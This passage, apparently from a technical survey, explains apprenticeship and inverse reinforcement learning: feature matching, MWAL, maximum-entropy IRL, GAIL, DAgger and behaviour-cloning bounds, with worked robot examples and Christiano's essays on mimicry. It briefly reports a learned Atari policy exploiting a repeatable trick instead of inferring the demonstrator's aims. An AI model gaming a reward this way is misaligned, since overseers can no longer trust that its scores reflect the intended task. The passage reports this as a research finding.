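Abbeel and Ng concluded that the algorithm reproduced all five styles qualitatively, and they published videos of the demonstrations and the learned policies. They could not measure performance because they had no true reward. People also picked each final policy from the list, which gives up the guarantee that comes with the mixture. The same people had demonstrated the styles, so they knew what they were looking for. The results show that the list contained a recognisable version of each style, but not that the algorithm can produce one unaided.

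### The cost of solving a new problem every round

Running thirty rounds means solving thirty reinforcement learning problems. That was manageable for a simplified highway, but on harder tasks, solving just one may take most of the available computing time.

One way out is to solve everything at once. Abbeel and Ng had suggested in 2004 that a linear program over visit rates might work, at least for small problems, and Syed and colleagues developed one in 2008. A linear program maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its main unknowns here are the entries x(s, a) of the occupancy measure. The constraints require that visits to each state add up:

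visits to s = chance of starting in s + γ × expected arrivals from other visits.

Any non-negative x that satisfies this for every state belongs to a real policy, which takes each action in proportion to x(s, a). The program then maximises the smallest amount by which the learner's total on any feature exceeds the expert's. (This assumes that more of each feature is better, so time near pedestrians would go in with a minus sign.)

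Syed and colleagues measured how long the algorithms took to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value, but did not time Abbeel and Ng's two versions. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds and the fastest version of Syed and Schapire's round-by-round algorithm took 308. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for each cell, the times were 11 seconds and 1,128. But in a driving simulator where the experts were far from optimal, the linear program's policies beat the experts but were worse than those of the slower algorithm. The linear program also needs an unknown for every pair of state and action (65,536 for the larger grid), so it cannot be used for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

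For larger problems, the learner has to find good policies by trial and error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) showed that, in the worst case, the number of practice steps grows exponentially with the length of the task, because the learner may have to try nearly every sequence of actions before it finds one that earns a reward. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences. They point out that this is odd, since imitating an expert ought to be easier than solving the task from scratch.

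Their remedy is to start the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations. A person learning a maze learns faster by starting a few steps from the exit, and an expert's recorded run includes such starting points. With these *expert resets*, the practice needed in each round grows only polynomially with the length of the task. But the learner then practises in places the expert reached, and an early mistake in a real run may take it elsewhere. In the worst case, the learner's loss grows with the square of the task's length, rather than in proportion to the length as it does with ordinary practice.

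Swamy and colleagues therefore also tested a compromise, FILTER, which starts some practice runs from expert states and the rest normally. They gave each learner 25 demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, and FILTER found good policies much faster than a strong conventional method on four tasks out of five. An even split worked best for walking and running. In mazes, starting every run from an expert state worked best, probably because the main difficulty there is finding the way.

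Resets are easy in most simulators, but a physical robot can't be placed in mid-stride at full speed. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids resets by training on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own. Its analysis requires each round's policy to be only about as good as the expert on the current reward, not the best possible. The geometric argument in the 2004 proof already allows this, because it uses only the fact that the new policy does at least as well as the expert, so a solver can stop well short of the optimum without slowing the guaranteed progress.

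All of this assumes that the expert's states are useful places to practise, which may not be true if the learner cannot do what the expert does from there. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives a condition under which expert resets still work in that case, and proves that it helps to add starting states that the learner's best possible policy would visit.

A quantum computer could also speed up each round, in theory. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) presents a quantum version of the 2004 loop and a conventional one for comparison. Both use an approximately optimal solver, whose error must stay well below ε². The quantum version's running time per round grows with the square roots of the number of features and the number of actions, while the conventional version's grows in proportion to both. But the quantum version's running time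 also grows with 1/(1 − γ) to the 16th power instead of the 7th, and with much higher powers of 1/ε. For γ = 0.9, the higher power of 1/(1 − γ) alone adds a factor of a billion, and a problem would need about 10^18 actions to offset it. These are upper bounds and the true running times may be lower, but they give no reason to expect a practical advantage.

### From the highway to helicopters

Abbeel, Ng and others at Stanford also worked with a real radio-controlled helicopter, about 1.4 metres long. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, along with two kinds of "funnel", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle while steeply tilted. The reward had 24 features, such as squared errors in position and squared changes in the controls. To choose the features'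 weights, the team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm.

The algorithm's intermediate weights often produced policies that were unsafe to fly. The delivery robot example suggests why. Its first weights rewarded time near pedestrians, so the resulting policy drove straight through a crowd. Such a policy is harmless in a simulator, but a helicopter that tries one may crash. Abbeel and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights by hand instead of using the algorithm's formula. They still compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's, and changed the weights of the features that differed most. For example, the helicopter oscillated under the first flip controller but not in the pilot's flips, so they raised the penalty for changing the controls. After a few rounds of adjustment, the helicopter flew twelve circuits of a funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert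 pilots can keep up that accuracy for one or two circuits.

By 2010 the group had moved further from feature matching. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes a method that works out the path the pilot was trying to fly. The pilot demonstrates a manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers select the five or so best attempts. The algorithm treats these as noisy versions of one intended path, flown at varying speeds, and estimates that path. The controller's reward then penalises departures from it, much like the reward for the 1997 robot arm that followed a demonstrated movement. This suits aerobatics, where the task is to fly a particular path and there is no traffic. The balance among features also matters much less. The researchers found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked, probably because the helicopter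 could actually fly the estimated path.

The group's earlier controllers had followed paths designed by hand. Compared with them, the new method cut the spread in the helicopter's position during rolls from 4.6 metres to 2.3. In the "tic-toc", the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail down, like an upside-down pendulum. Hand-designed paths for this manoeuvre had failed repeatedly, but the helicopter flew the learned one at the first attempt. The pilot agreed that it now flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

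## Can the apprentice do better than the expert, and what if it cannot do as well?

A learner that only matches feature expectations does no better than the expert, even when it easily could. The delivery robot's policy C, at (9, 1), makes more progress than the operator, at (7, 1), while spending the same time near pedestrians. But the learner has no information that progress is good.

### A game against the weights

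Syed and Schapire get that information from the designer, whom they ask to define each feature so that, other things being equal, more of it is better. Time near pedestrians therefore gets a minus sign again. The true weights are then never negative, and they scale them to add up to 1. The designer has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters.

Apprenticeship learning then becomes a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ. An imaginary opponent picks the weights w that make this mixture look worst against the expert. The best result the learner can guarantee is the *value of the game*:

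v* = max over ψ of [ min over w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ(expert)) ].

For the delivery robot, the game fits in a small table, which compares each policy with the operator.

| Advantage over the operator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra progress | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Less time near pedestrians | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The learner picks a column or a mixture of columns, and the opponent picks a row or a weighted average of the rows. C never does worse than the operator, but it gains nothing if the opponent puts all the weight on pedestrians. Mixing 60 per cent C with 40 per cent B gives (7.4, 0.6), which is 0.4 better than the operator on both features. Every permitted weighting averages these two advantages, so the robot beats the operator by 0.4 whatever the true weights are. No mixture can guarantee more, because if the opponent puts 0.2 on progress and 0.8 on pedestrians, B and C both gain exactly 0.4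 and A loses 1.8.

This caution has a price. If the two features matter equally, C on its own would beat the operator by 1.

The value of the game is never negative, provided the learner can do whatever the expert can. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent commits to the weights first, the learner can answer with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

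### Multiplicative weights

Most tasks have too many policies for such a table, so Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), uses only the solver and a way to compute feature expectations:

1. Give all k features equal weight.
2. Use the solver to find the best policy for the reward w · φ.
3. Compute that policy's advantage over the expert on each feature, and rescale it to a number G between 0 and 1.
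4. Multiply each feature's weight by β^G, where β is slightly less than 1. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and go back to step 2.
5. After T rounds, return a mixture that uses each of the T policies equally often.

The weights shrink fastest on features where the learner is already ahead, so the next reward puts more emphasis on the others. Syed and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

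value of ψ ≥ value of expert + v* − ε,

if the solver is exact, the features capture the whole reward, and

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ), with ε′ = ε/3.

For the robot, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, this means about 11,200 rounds. The solver returns C for roughly the first 2,500, until the weight on pedestrians has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. After that, it returns C three times for every two times it returns B. The final mixture includes the early rounds, so it uses C 69 per cent of the time and beats the operator by 0.76 on progress and 0.31 on pedestrians.

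That is a lot of rounds for two features, but the number grows slowly as features are added. Going from 2 features to 64 multiplies it by 6, whereas it multiplies Abbeel and Ng's bound by about 60 at the same accuracy.

### What the designer's knowledge is worth

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection version of the 2004 algorithm in a simple driving simulator. The three features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

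| Demonstrations from | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

MWAL's policy had half as many collisions as the fast expert without driving any slower. Its success with the bad expert is less impressive, because MWAL got the same figures with no demonstrations. The bad expert also wanted to hit cars, so MWAL's policy fails by that expert's standards. Unlike the 2004 algorithm, MWAL with these features cannot learn a nasty driving style.

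A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then put half the weight on each so that they cancel out, which means a single doubtful feature reduces the learner's advantage, v*, to zero. If the designer does this for every feature, MWAL goes back to mimicking the expert.

The version without an expert sets μ(expert) to zero. For the delivery robot, this version would always choose B, because an opponent who cares only about pedestrians penalises any time near them. But if the designer had measured time *away* from pedestrians (10 minus the time near them), it would choose C. With an expert, this choice of zero point makes no difference, because it cancels when μ(expert) is subtracted. Even a mediocre demonstration is therefore useful as a reference point.

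MWAL guarantees an advantage only on average, which may not satisfy someone who judges each run separately. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, try to beat every demonstration on every feature. They assume that people settle for acceptable behaviour, and that their standards may change with experience or fatigue. For each demonstration and each cost feature, the learner pays a penalty of

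max(0, α × (learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1),

which is zero only if the learner's cost is lower by at least 1/α.

In a simulated moon landing, a mediocre program's demonstrations scored 113 on average, and most versions of the method scored about 268 after learning from them. With demonstrations from human players, which averaged 173, one version scored 193 but the other four scored between −487 and 6. The costs included squared distance from the landing pad, speed and tilt, so the designer had already described much of what makes a good landing.

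### Learning from rankings and curiosity

A ranking can replace some of this knowledge. Suppose the operator prefers a run with totals (7, 1) to one with (8, 3). Then avoiding a unit of time near pedestrians must be worth more than half a unit of progress. This is enough to show that C is better than A.

Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, apply this idea to feature expectations. They look for weights that separate better demonstrators from worse ones by the widest margins. A good demonstrator may never go near a disaster, so good demonstrations alone can't teach the learner to tell harmless alternatives from terrible ones. On a small grid, their policy performed at least 20 per cent better than the 2004 algorithm's. But they had built the grid so that demonstrations of the best policy would not show the difference between good and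 bad rows, and had chosen lower-ranked demonstrators whose behaviour would. They also ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by how much of the day their cabs were empty. The resulting reward gave the airport a high value even though the best drivers did not go there often. Nobody tested whether drivers who followed this reward would find more passengers.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for hand-made features. Its method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each screen of a video game a reward, so that better-ranked runs get higher totals. If two runs have predicted totals of R₁ and R₂, the network's probability that the second is better is exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise the learned reward, including in situations no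 demonstrator reached.

From 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best one in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout against the best demonstration's 32, and 587 in Enduro against 84, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. Its biggest success, 32,346 points against 800 in Q*bert, probably did not come from inferring the demonstrator's aims. The learned reward was a poor predictor of good play in that game, and the policy had found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations from videos, they ordered 63 to 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. Trained on those rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

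More recently, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) added curiosity in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*. They reward the learner for resembling the expert, for visiting unfamiliar states, and for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. Each demonstration was a tenth of the play up to the first lost life. The learner beat the expert in all six Atari games, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score. Without the reward for resemblance, it still averaged 4.71 times. Most of the gain therefore came from exploration, which suits games that reward players for reaching new places. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this, and their gains on simulated robots were smaller.

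### The star the learner cannot reach

So far, we have assumed that the learner can do whatever the expert does. A robot with slower hands or poorer sensors than the expert may not be able to. The expert's true feature expectations can then lie outside the set the learner can reach, so that no mixture of the learner's policies matches them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discusses this case in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He points out that the "reward" in each round of the 2004 algorithm works as a classifier that distinguishes the human from the machine. The solver then looks for a policy that the classifier will label "human". The delivery robot's first weights, which rewarded time near pedestrians, helped to identify the operator but did not reflect anything the operator wanted.

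Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game, and the learner can't. The classifier may rely on stars alone. A learner trained on that reward will keep trying to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as many points as the human.

How much harm this does depends on which policy the designer keeps. Suppose the human's totals are 8 points and 6 stars. The learner can choose between a policy that gets 8 points and no stars and one that gets 2 points and 3 stars. If the projection version starts from the first policy, it puts a weight of 0 on points and 6 on stars, so the solver returns the second policy. The mixture closest to the human uses the second policy in 40 per cent of runs and averages 5.6 points. If only points matter, that is 30 per cent worse than using the first policy alone.

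Syed and Schapire's game produces an even lower score here, because its best mixture for the worst case earns only 4 points. The game's value is −4 because the learner can no longer do what the expert does. But if the learner could not get any stars, the closest match would be the 8-point policy, and matching would do no harm. In all these cases the 2004 algorithm's margin stays large, so the designer can at least see that the match has failed.

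Christiano also writes that the method will copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the expert. This is true of an exact match, but the designer decides what is measurable. The highway features, for example, left out lane changes. Leaving out the stars would solve the problem above, as long as the designer is sure that they don't matter.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives an example in which imitation makes a robot fail at a task it can do. A person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. Since the person never takes ten seconds, the robot's best chance of behaving exactly like the person is to knock the pile over every time. Imitation is appealing for safety because the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do, but here the user would want the robot to stack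 the blocks slowly, which the user never does.

Feature matching handles this example better if the designer includes success as a feature. If success is scored as 0 or 1 and time is measured as a fraction of a minute, slow stacking differs from the person's performance by 0.05 in success and about 0.12 in time, while constant failure differs by 0.95 in success.

### Asking the expert to change

Christiano's remedy is for the expert to adapt to the learner as well. The human still has to complete the task, but tries to do it in a way that the classifier will label as the machine's. In the star example, the human looks at the classifier, sees that it depends on stars, and stops collecting them. The human's totals become (8, 0), which the learner can match exactly.

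This works only for tasks that the human and the machine can do in the same way. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the result as the "intersection" of their abilities. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. The human also has to understand the classifier, which is easy when it has two weights but not when it is a large neural network.

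*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of apprenticeship learning in which the expert is also a program. This teacher has full information about its surroundings, while the student has only a camera or some other limited view. The method penalises the teacher for entering situations in which the student would act differently from it. In one maze, the student could not tell the safe path from lava. An ordinary teacher took the path through the maze, and its student failed. A teacher trained with the penalty walked around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

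In simulated drone flights among pillars, adapting the teacher raised the student's success rate from 38 to 46 per cent. The adapted teacher had learned to point the camera where it was flying. Plain behavioural cloning had a success rate of only 5 per cent, but most of the improvement over cloning came from letting teacher and student share part of their networks. The 8-point gain from adapting the teacher is small compared with the variation among three training runs. The effect was clearer when a robot arm had to open a drawer, where success rose from 61 to 88 per cent. These results support the idea of giving demonstrations that are easier to imitate, but the teacher had a reward function to train on and could practise thousands of times, whereas a human expert would have to make the adjustment by judgement.

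A teacher can misjudge a learner. In *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), simulated teachers chose demonstrations to suit each learner. When they saw little of the learner's behaviour, teachers with an accurate model of how it behaves still helped, but those that wrongly assumed it was highly rational did worse than a teacher that gave every learner the same well-chosen demonstration.

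Small language models provide another test, because developers often train them on worked solutions written by larger ones. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared training on long, reflective solutions with training on short ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0 on mathematics tests after training on long solutions and 34.2 after short ones. A model with 32 billion parameters did better with long solutions, averaging 73.0 compared with 59.3 for short ones. For a model with 3 billion parameters, a mixture with one long solution in five worked better than either kind alone.

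*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) weakens this evidence for easier demonstrations by showing that most of the students had scored higher before they saw any of the solutions. On tasks where training did help, a much stronger teacher usually produced students at least as good as a weaker teacher's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. An easier demonstration is therefore worth trying when the student is small, but a designer should first check that the student gains anything from demonstrations.

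The learner can also do the adapting. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent that detects when it cannot make the expert's next move and looks for another route to a state the expert visited later. It learned up to 64 per cent faster than the comparison methods. But unlike an apprentice in the narrow sense, it also receives the true reward during training.

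### Does mimicry stop at human level?

According to Christiano, many AI safety researchers ignored mimicry because it seemed unable to exceed human ability. He replies that the expert can use AI systems too. A person working with an AI assistant demonstrates the task, a new system learns to imitate the pair, and this system becomes the assistant for the next round. He thinks the more serious problem is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the goal in some other way.

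The reply is correct about the mathematics, since the 2004 guarantee does not require the expert to be an unaided human. Whether performance improves from round to round depends on how much is lost when the next learner learns from the pair. Suppose assistance makes the human 20 per cent better. If the next learner keeps 90 per cent of the pair's performance, each round gains 8 per cent, but if it keeps only 80 per cent, each round loses 4 per cent.

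In Messikommer and colleagues' results, this share varied widely, even with a teacher that adapts to its student. Their students kept 88 per cent of the teacher's success rate at opening drawers, but less than half of it when flying among pillars. Christiano himself is unsure how often such a process would work when the expert also has to adapt to the learner.

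## How do later methods choose among matching policies, and do they beat copying actions?

Several policies often match the expert's feature expectations, and the 2004 algorithm returns whichever match its search reaches. Suppose the delivery robot has a fourth policy, D, which follows a canal path and has feature expectations of (7, 1), the same as the operator's. The robot can match the operator by always using D, by using the earlier mixture of A, B and C, or by any blend of the two. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among such matches, and it supplies one.

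### The least committed match

Their rule, the principle of maximum entropy, is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the data. *Entropy*, −Σ P log P, measures the spread. It is zero if the robot always takes the same route and highest if all routes are equally likely. Any other matching distribution would favour some routes without support from the demonstrations.

Write ζ for a route, f(ζ) for its feature totals and f_E for the average totals in the demonstrations. The learner looks for the probabilities P(ζ) that maximise the entropy, subject to two constraints: the average of f(ζ) must equal f_E, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features, c for the sum) and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

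−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + c = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all routes. The multipliers θ play the part of reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7.

To find θ, the learner maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The log-probability of a demonstrated route is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own average feature totals. The gradient is therefore

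expert's features − model's features.

If the model's routes have more of a feature than the expert's, the learner lowers that feature's weight. Any local optimum is also a global one, so small steps lead to the best answer. At that point the gradient is zero, which means the model's features match the expert's and the 2004 guarantee applies.

For the delivery robot, assume that each policy always follows one fixed route. With θ = (0, 0), all four routes are equally likely and average (7.75, 1.5), compared with the operator's (7, 1), so the first gradient is (−0.75, −0.5). The steps end at θ = (−0.15, −0.08), where the robot uses A in 13 per cent of runs, B in 40, C in 20 and D in 27. The weight on progress is negative because choosing equally among these four routes makes more progress on average than the operator did, although the operator may well value progress. The weights depend on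 which routes the model includes, so they do not directly measure the operator's aims.

Most tasks have too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues therefore work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all routes from each state. An action's share of that sum is its probability. These probabilities define a single random policy, so the robot does not need to draw a policy from a mixture at the start. A forward pass then computes how often the model visits each state.

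### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states. The 22 features were the miles of each type of road in a route and the number of turns of each kind. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

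Maximum margin planning, one alternative to the maximum-entropy model, searches for weights that make the drivers' routes clearly better than other routes. Another alternative, the action-based model, picks a turn at random at each junction, with higher probability for turns that lead to better routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model splits its choice evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets a probability of 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

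| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model beats the best competing model by a statistically significant margin, but only by about one percentage point on the first measure and two on the second. Its advantage is clearer in the probabilities it assigns to drivers' routes, where a better rule for choosing among distributions ought to help most. The average log-probability of a route was −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the action-based model, so a typical route is about 2.9 times as likely under the maximum-entropy model. The test measures how well the model predicts drivers, not how well a cab would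 do by following it.

### When outcomes depend on luck

The exponential formula assumes that the driver fully controls the route. That is reasonable for a road network, where a left turn always leads to the same street, but many actions can lead to more than one result. Ziebart and colleagues handled uncertain results by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

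Gleave and Toyer give an example where this fails badly. A safe path always leads to a goal worth 1. A shortcut leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of e¹, or 2.72. The lucky shortcut has half that, 1.36, and the unlucky one has practically none. The model therefore gives the lucky shortcut a probability of one third and the unlucky one almost zero. A robot that followed this policy would take the shortcut in a third of runs, hit the bad state in one run out of six, and average about −16.

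Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in 2010 by maximising *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices:

H(π) = E[ −log π(a₀ | s₀) − γ log π(a₁ | s₁) − … ].

The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the surroundings, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Under causal entropy, the best policy for given weights satisfies

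Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(next state) ]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

This is ordinary planning with the maximum over actions replaced by a softer version. The model now averages over chance outcomes before exponentiating, so the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5 and the safe path is worth 1. The policy therefore takes the shortcut about once in 10²² runs. The gradient is still the expert's features minus the model's. The two methods agree when each action has only one possible outcome, so the correction does not affect the taxi results.

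Causal entropy also lets the learner treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes. The policy above gives every action a nonzero probability, so a demonstration need not be optimal for any reward. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks.

### Replacing the features with a classifier

These methods still match only the features that the designer supplies. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) removed that restriction by allowing the reward to be any function of state and action. To match the expert under every such reward, the learner must match the expert's whole occupancy measure. That requirement also determines the policy, because among policies that depend only on the current state, each occupancy measure belongs to just one.

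An exact match is useless in a large task, however. Most pairs of states and actions never appear in the demonstrations, so the learner would have to avoid them completely. Ho and Ermon instead train a *discriminator*, a neural network D that estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The full problem is

min over π, max over D: E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π),

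where H is causal entropy and λ sets its importance. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / ( ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_expert(s, a) ),

where ρ is the occupancy measure. With this D, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. This divergence is a measure of difference that is zero only if they are the same, in which case D is ½ everywhere the expert goes.

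Here the reward is literally a classifier, as Christiano described it. Ho and Ermon also show how the older methods fit the same framework. If the reward must be a weighted sum of given features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the learner minimises the distance between its feature expectations and the expert's, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, the result is Syed and Schapire's game.

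In each round of training, the learner runs its policy in the simulator, adjusts the discriminator slightly, and then changes the policy slightly so that its actions look more like the expert's. Unlike the 2004 algorithm, it doesn't solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) extends this approach to several agents.

Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. The experts were programs trained on the true reward, and each demonstration consisted of about 50 state–action pairs. On the humanoid, the adversarial method matched the expert at every number of demonstrations tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. On a four-legged robot, Abbeel and Ng's method and Syed and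 Schapire's method, both adapted to use neural network policies, did worse than random actions. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

The adversarial learner used few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from the true reward. Its results may also be partly due to how the tasks end. The reward −log D is always positive, so a robot collects more of it by staying upright longer, whatever the expert did. Gleave and Toyer note that a simulated hopping robot can look competent when its only reward is a fixed amount for every step until it falls. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses both the amount of practice and this bias in the reward.

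### How small mistakes add up

The usual explanation for cloning's poor results on tasks like the humanoid is *compounding error*, the drift that Pomerleau had noticed, in which one mistake takes the clone somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and the clone has a probability ε of disagreeing with the expert at each step of the expert's own runs. In the worst case, it earns nothing after its first mistake. The chance of making that first mistake at step t is at most ε, and the mistake costs at most the H − t + 1 points that remain. Adding up over all steps gives

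loss ≤ ε × [ H + (H − 1) + … + 1 ] = εH(H + 1)/2,

which is of order εH². On a highway drive of 1,200 steps, with one mistake in 10,000 steps, the loss can reach 72 points out of 1,200. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that growth with H² can really occur, even in a world with only three states.

Suppose a learner matches whole trajectories, so that the state–action frequencies in its own runs differ from the expert's by at most ε. Its average reward per step then differs from the expert's by at most ε, so it loses at most εH in total. With the same numbers, that bound is 0.12 points.

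This comparison makes matching look better than it is, because ε measures a different error for each method. For cloning, it measures mistakes in states the expert visits, while for matching it measures how far the learner's state–action frequencies are from the expert's. A clone with a per-step error of 0.0001 may have frequencies that are off by 0.06. To get them within 0.0001, a learner must practise in the environment and have enough demonstrations to estimate the expert's frequencies that precisely.

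The clone can also be corrected by querying the expert. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues in 2011, the learner drives and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. The learner adds these examples to its data, retrains and drives again. Its loss is of order μεH, where ε is now its error rate on its own runs and μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Where drifting out of lane is easy to correct, μ is small. On a cliff road, μ may be as large as H, in which case DAgger loses its advantage over cloning.

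### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can often avoid this penalty. They analyse cloning with *logarithmic loss*, which chooses the policy that minimises the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded steps. This policy makes the demonstrations most probable, and developers train most language models the same way.

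Their proof counts the runs that contain a mistake, rather than every mistake. Let p be the chance that the clone disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once during an expert run. Until the first disagreement, the clone and the expert produce the same run, so p is also the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once when it acts by itself. If the total reward for a run is between 0 and R, the loss is at most R × p.

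The older analysis bounds the per-step error and then multiplies it by RH. Either part can be exact, but not both at once. If the clone's mistakes are concentrated in a few bad runs, the per-step error can be as large as p, but multiplying by H counts each bad run many times. If every bad run contains just one mistake, multiplying by H doesn't overcount, but the per-step error is only p/H.

With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

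loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to come within a tenth of the maximum reward, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. If each step is worth up to one point, then R = H, and the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

The theorem makes three assumptions that may fail in practice:

- One of the candidate policies must be exactly the expert's. If the best candidate still errs at some steady rate per step, cloning that simply counts wrong actions can again lose an amount of order H². Logarithmic loss avoids this only under a stricter measure of how far the best candidate is from the expert. The camera-only drones that cloned a fully informed teacher violated this assumption.
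- The learner must use the same policy throughout the run. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic penalty returns.
- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert's choices are partly random, the loss may shrink only with the square root of n, and keeping it below a fixed number of points can take a number of demonstrations of order H².

Foster and colleagues prove that, for random experts, even a learner that can query the expert needs as many demonstrations as cloning in the worst case, so the quadratic growth is not specific to cloning. For deterministic experts, they prove a similar limit that holds even if the learner also has the transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, no method, including trajectory matching, is guaranteed to beat cloning on every task.

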